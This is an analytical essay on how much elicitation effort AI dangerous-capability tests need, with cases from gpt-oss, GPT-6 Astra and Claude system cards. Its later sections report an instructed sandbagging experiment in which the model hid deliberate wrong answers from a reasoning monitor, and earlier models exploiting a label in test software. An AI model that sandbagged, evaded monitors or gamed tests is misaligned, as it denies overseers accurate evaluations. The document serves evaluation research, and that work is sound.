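Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much elicitation effort was enough. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model as a well-funded attacker might, which they called *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed the attacker could collect specialist data and run advanced training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods, which few criminals could have matched.

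OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. This took little adjustment and did not noticeably harm its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from public and internal collections. To train it on laboratory protocols, they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for gpt-oss to find.

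For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

The team first compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. After the extra training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any test.

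The second comparison was with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most of the biology tests an existing open model, without the extra training, scored at or near its level.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk without significantly advancing what open models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

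The claim about added risk is easier to defend than the claim about the threshold. The team did not retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But if the team missed a good way to improve gpt-oss, the model was closer to High than it seemed. The comparison with o3 also leaves the size of the safety margin unclear, because it does not show how far below High o3 was. OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

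The study tested some obvious ways an attacker might do better. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology collections. The team did not try restoring such material, as an attacker might, but it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without the halving, and the two did about equally well in biology. That suggests an attacker would gain little quickly by restoring the data.

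An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Testers who want to match a misuser therefore have to base their number of attempts on the misuser's risk of detection as well as their budget.

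The study was unusually thorough in imitating a strong attacker in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about what people will do with the same weights in 2028. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to make much difference.

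### When a negative result expires

Suppose a plausible misuser can spend $50,000, and testers have spent the same amount on a model without getting it to complete the attack. If a million tokens cost $1, the testers have used 50 billion tokens. A year later, the same model costs a tenth as much to run. The misuser can now buy 500 billion tokens with $50,000, but the testers only tried 50 billion.

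The old result still covers the first 50 billion tokens, which now cost $5,000. It remains evidence that a misuser with $5,000 would fail using the methods the testers tried. The table shows how quickly the budget it covers shrinks if prices keep falling at this rate.

| Time since the test | Current price of the tokens the testers used | What they would have had to spend to cover a $50,000 misuser until now |
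|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 months | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| 1 year | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 years | $500 | $5 million |

The results of a drug trial do not become outdated when the drug becomes cheaper. More people may take it, but the risk to each patient at a given dose stays the same.

The effect of cheaper tokens depends on whether the score was still rising with the budget when the test ended. If it had stopped rising, a misuser gains little from them. If it was still rising by five percentage points with each doubling of the budget, a tenfold increase in the budget would add about 17 points. At that rate, with token prices falling tenfold each year, a model that scored 10% on a set of attacks at the time of the test might reach 27% after one year, 43% after two and 60% after three, for the same money. With a danger threshold of 50%, the negative result would hold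 for more than two years. Testers who know the slope can use it to choose a safety margin and a date for the next test.

This calculation applies only when the same model becomes cheaper to run. METR cites research showing that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls dramatically over time. When the cost falls because a newer model does the same work more cheaply, the old result is not evidence of what the newer model can do, so the newer model needs its own test.

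New elicitation methods can make a negative result out of date much sooner than falling token prices would. Suppose a misuser with $50,000 would have needed half of it to pay a programmer for a good scaffold. If someone publishes a better scaffold for free, the misuser can spend the whole sum on tokens and get more from each one. The old result then applies only to people who don't use the new scaffold, even if token prices haven't changed.

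A developer that runs the model on its own servers can spend enough on elicitation for the test to cover one year, then repeat the test each year and restrict access if the result changes. If it releases the weights, it has to decide in advance how many years the first test should cover. At the rate in the table, it would have to spend $5 million to cover two years against a misuser with $50,000, and people will be able to run the model for much longer than that.

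## What do rules require and test reports disclose about elicitation?

Readers can judge a negative result only if the report explains how the testers looked for the harm. Medical researchers have a checklist for this in CONSORT, a set of standards for reports of randomised trials. Its 2001 version had one item on harms. According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, an extension on harms followed in 2004 because evidence had accumulated that trial reports described harms poorly and gave them too little attention compared with benefits.

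The 2022 version, CONSORT Harms 2022, asks researchers to define in advance the harms they will measure, "including how and when they were assessed". They should explain any changes to these plans after the trial began, and describe how they identified harms they had not planned to measure. They should also report whether the people assessing harms knew which treatment each patient had received. If the liver trial's report followed this guidance, readers would learn whether the doctors tested everyone's blood each month or waited for complaints, which is most of what they need to estimate d, the share of harms that reach the results.

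Many researchers don't follow the checklist. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* reviews 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. The reports of 56 trials describe the treatment in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, but only 14 properly define the benefits and harms measured and explain how and when the researchers assessed them. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* reviews eight trials of the drug MDMA. Only three met the requirement on defining and assessing benefits and harms, and the median trial met half of the checklist items that applied to it. Both reviews cover narrow fields, so these figures may not hold for drug trials in general.

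For an AI test, the counterpart of "how and when" is mostly elicitation. A report that met the same standard would state the token budget, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts and the date. It would also give the margin between the model's score and the danger threshold, because readers have to allow for capabilities the testers missed.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. They may instead show it in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties began in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. From then, the European Commission can ask for information, demand access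 to a model or have it recalled.

An appendix to the Code requires developers to use at least "state-of-the-art elicitation methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

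Under the Code, testers should therefore match the resources of both misusers and expected users, which may be very different. An amateur misuser might have $100 to spend, while an ordinary business customer might run an agent for a week. A developer that tested only at the amateur's budget would not have matched the expected use.

"State of the art" also changes as people publish better scaffolds, so a developer can't rely on a fixed list of techniques. The wording doesn't specify how many tokens to use. Fine-tuning is only one of the examples, so a developer might argue that it is unnecessary when misusers can't fine-tune the model.

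METR (2025) published the text of a safety framework with notes showing which parts derive from the Code. The framework calls for retesting at "specific trigger points" during development and after release, some of which lead to a light evaluation and others to a full one. It also calls for appropriate safety margins. The developer still has to decide what the triggers are and how large the margins should be.

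### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Several AI companies have published policies, usually called frameworks, for managing severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) is fairly specific about who might misuse its models. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it concerns a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Testers could use these descriptions to set their own budget and choose whom to hire.

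However, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, but acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The policy does include one fairly exact standard for measuring Anthropic's staff against outsiders. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The standard applies to safeguards, not dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic can check it by counting the jailbreaks that outsiders find and its own staff miss. A similar contest for elicitation would show whether the company's testers were better than a large group of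 motivated outsiders.

Anthropic's earlier commitments were more precise, and it did not always meet them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, because staff were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.
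- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low.
- In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic had no method that could predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates.

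This is the kind of disclosure CONSORT Harms recommends, because it covers both the plan and departures from it. The missing techniques were simple, which suggests that even a well-funded developer can overlook them under a deadline.

In the current version, Anthropic has replaced tests at fixed intervals with Risk Reports covering all its released models. AI for Less Suffering quotes the company's announcement that these will appear every three to six months. In the same announcement, Anthropic calls preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In February 2026, the company had already said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said this judgement was more subjective than it would like.

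Thresholds can change too. To track the threat better, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The blogger Zvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-class expertise, whereas before it only had to help threat actors significantly. If he is right, the same scores could have been a positive result in April and a negative one in June, so a report also needs to quote the threshold it used.

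OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines its biological thresholds by who might misuse the model. As in the gpt-oss study, the High threshold concerns help for novices. Critical, the next level up, concerns help for an expert who wants to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold concerns what the model can do without human help, so the misuser's skill matters much less. When testing, OpenAI either counts each refusal as a success or uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

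### How researchers scored the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score with an explanation, quoted the relevant passages and suggested improvements.

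Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. One criterion is whether a company has justified its elicitation effort by comparing it with what misusers could do. One developer scored 75% on it, more than twice the best overall score, so elicitation was a relatively strong part of that developer's framework.

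The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in writing, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score applies to an older version.

Vague wording may have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. The researchers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be harder to catch a company breaking a promise of "appropriate" elicitation than a promise of at least 50 million tokens per attempt, which anyone with access to the logs could check.

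### What developers disclosed in 2025

A framework describes what a company intends to do, so readers must check its test reports to learn what it did. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models. It found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The other three disclosed different things. Anthropic reported using a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its weapons-related tests and allowing five attempts at some long virology questions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at its hacking puzzles and simulated networks. It also listed custom training, scaffolds and prompts among its methods but didn't specify which tests used them, so readers can't tell from the list whether a particular low score came from a model that doesn't refuse requests.

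Google DeepMind gave more numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It allowed between 10 and 50 attempts at its cyber tasks, and its budgets for the machine-learning research tests were 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both budgets total about 32 hours, so readers can see how the testers divided the same amount of time into shorter or longer runs. As the results for repeated attempts showed, that choice can change a score considerably.

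A small error in such a figure can mislead readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave the budget for one test as "a 1M token limit", which Anthropic corrected six days later to "an unlimited token budget". The correction greatly changes what a low score would mean, because a million tokens is too few for many of the longer tasks that recent models can do.

### A negative finding about GPT-6 Astra

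A *system card* is the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model does not reach the Critical threshold in biology. This finding relies on four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
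| Packaging of a modified virus shell | 0.600 | 0.528 | — |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

All the results are on the safe side of thresholds that OpenAI describes as preliminary. OpenAI set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The next table compares what OpenAI wrote about elicitation with what a reader would still need to know.

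| | What the reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | OpenAI warns that longer runs might bring out more | The token or time limit for each of the four tests |
| Scaffold | Some of the tools, such as Python, web search and specialised biology models | How the model used them, and which other scaffolds the testers tried |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI ran a helpful-only version on three of the tests | Whether anyone trained Astra on similar tasks |
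| Attempts | OpenAI reports the better of the two versions' results on one test | How many times each version tried |
| Margin | The scores and the thresholds | How far better elicitation might raise the scores |

The missing margin matters most for the virus shell, where Astra was only 0.072 below the threshold. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost the same score, 0.529. Both models may have reached the limit of what anyone could predict from the data, or they may have run into the same obstacle, such as the lack of a graphics processor in the computer they used. A second result with a larger budget or a different scaffold would help readers choose between these explanations.

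The helpful-only results are more reassuring. Removing refusals made little difference on the other tests, and the score on the human protein even fell. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain why Astra didn't reach those thresholds, though removing them doesn't show how much targeted training would improve its performance.

Refusals made a much larger difference in one of OpenAI's easier biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 63% correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%, which by itself would have been a negative result. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90%.

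Reports that adjust scores for refusals need to define the adjustment, because methods differ. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculation instead of counting them as successes. The figures for the 60 questions correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers, so SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods lead to the same conclusion on this test, but they might not on a test with more refusals.

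Another result suggests that a very low score can point to a problem with the test. In each task of one protein-binding test, exactly one of five candidates was a true binder. Astra scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would score about 20% if a model gets credit for naming the true binder. OpenAI hadn't told the model how many binders there were, so it may have named too many or none. If so, the score would be weak evidence about its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test partly because some earlier versions of the model worked out the number of binders from a label left in the test software.

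### Control results and the contrast with cyber tests

The card also contains something close to a positive control for sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret.

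OpenAI had told Astra to sandbag in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that it sandbagged on the biology tests. The experiment also didn't test elicitation, since nobody tried to recover the hidden answers by fine-tuning. But it does mean that the lack of flags from the monitors during the biology tests is weak evidence that Astra wasn't sandbagging. A report should put a control result like this next to the negative finding it affects, so that readers don't have to find it in another chapter.

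OpenAI gives much more detail about its positive findings in cybersecurity. It tested whether Astra could break into a hardened web browser, using its standard Codex scaffold at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervising the test were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser without some of its usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

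Readers need such details more for the biology tests, where a better scaffold might have changed the result.

OpenAI found that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement. In a test on real bugs from OpenAI's own research, Astra solved 32 of 41 problems (78%). OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High, but the accompanying text does not give the threshold, so a reader can't calculate the margin. OpenAI does state the budget for another test, in which Astra had one graphics processor and five hours to improve a small language model. The original version of that test allowed ten hours, so a low score on the shorter version is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

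### Claude Opus 5 and findings by comparison

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, instead compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new worrying signs about its alignment.

A reader needs to know the budget, scaffold, fine-tuning and number of attempts for both models to check the claim about capability. If the testers worked harder on Fable 5, perhaps because it was their most powerful public model at the time, Opus 5 might seem weaker than it is. Equal effort would make the comparison fair, but both models could still be capable of more than the tests showed. As with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, the reader also needs to know how far the earlier model was from the danger thresholds.

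A comparison also depends on the earlier judgement still being valid. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone relying on the July finding would need to know this, even though Opus 5 itself had not changed. This is another reason for a negative finding to have an expiry date and list the events that would end it sooner.

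### Should developers keep their methods secret?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A training recipe that removes a model's refusals, or a scaffold that makes it better at attacking networks, would save time and money for anyone misusing the model. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, the detailed configurations, and how the attacks worked, because some systems may still be vulnerable. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private, though it has shared them with selected outsiders.

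Keeping test questions secret can also keep a test useful. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score. If developers publish their test questions, future models may learn the answers in training, and their scores would then no longer measure skill.

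These reasons apply mainly to recipes and test questions. A misuser would probably gain little from learning that testers made 20 attempts with 50 million tokens each, or that the best score was 30% below the threshold. A failed method is less useful to a misuser than one that worked, although a full list of failures might show which ideas to skip. Developers could therefore publish most of the numbers a reader needs without explaining how to repeat the work.

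An outside evaluator can check the remaining details in confidence. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the EU's Code must have independent external evaluators test their models. They are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator, or if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparing benchmark scores, so it has the same weakness as any finding by comparison. If testers under-elicited the new model, it could look similar enough to avoid the external testing that might have revealed the under-elicitation.

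In its announcement, Anthropic promises external reviewers full or nearly full access to its Risk Reports, and the reviewers will comment publicly on the company's reasoning. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval. This partly addresses the worry that a developer will choose a friendly reviewer.

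A reviewer who reads that the testers tried six scaffolds can judge whether six is a reasonable number, but needs access to the model to find out whether a seventh would have worked. SecureBio could try its own methods because OpenAI gave it a helpful-only version of Astra and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Evaluators also often have little time. The AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitors, such as controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but did not directly test whether the model could evade them. The institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. It disclosed these limits in its summary and drew no conclusion about how well monitors work on Astra overall. A confidential check is most useful when the evaluator publishes details such as how long it had, which version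 of the model it used, and whether it tried to beat the developer's score.

### A model negative statement

A developer could put the essential information about a negative result into a few sentences without revealing a dangerous method. Here is an example for the simulated network, with invented numbers:

> In September 2026, eight testers, standing in for a criminal group with $15,000 to spend, tried to get Model M to take over a simulated company network. They used a version trained not to refuse, fine-tuned it on 200 solved exercises from other networks, and gave it a command line, saved notes and up to 100 million tokens per run. It failed all 500 runs, so its success rate with this method is probably below 0.6%. The runs cost $50,000 in total. The testers used the same procedure on similar models in which another team had hidden 20 network-attack abilities, and recovered 18 of them.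 Model M's best run completed 11 of the attack's 32 steps, and the danger threshold is 20. No change of method during development had added more than four steps. This result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or releases its weights, or if a new scaffold takes the model past 15 steps.

A reader can check the reasoning with the methods described earlier. Recovering 18 of 20 planted abilities gives a detection probability of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If the chance that the model had the ability was 30% before the test, it is about 4% after the negative result, or 12% if the detection probability is only 68%. The expiry date assumes that token prices fall tenfold each year. At that rate, $15,000 will buy about as many tokens by the end of March as $47,000 did at the time of the test, and $47,000 is nearly all that the testers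 spent.
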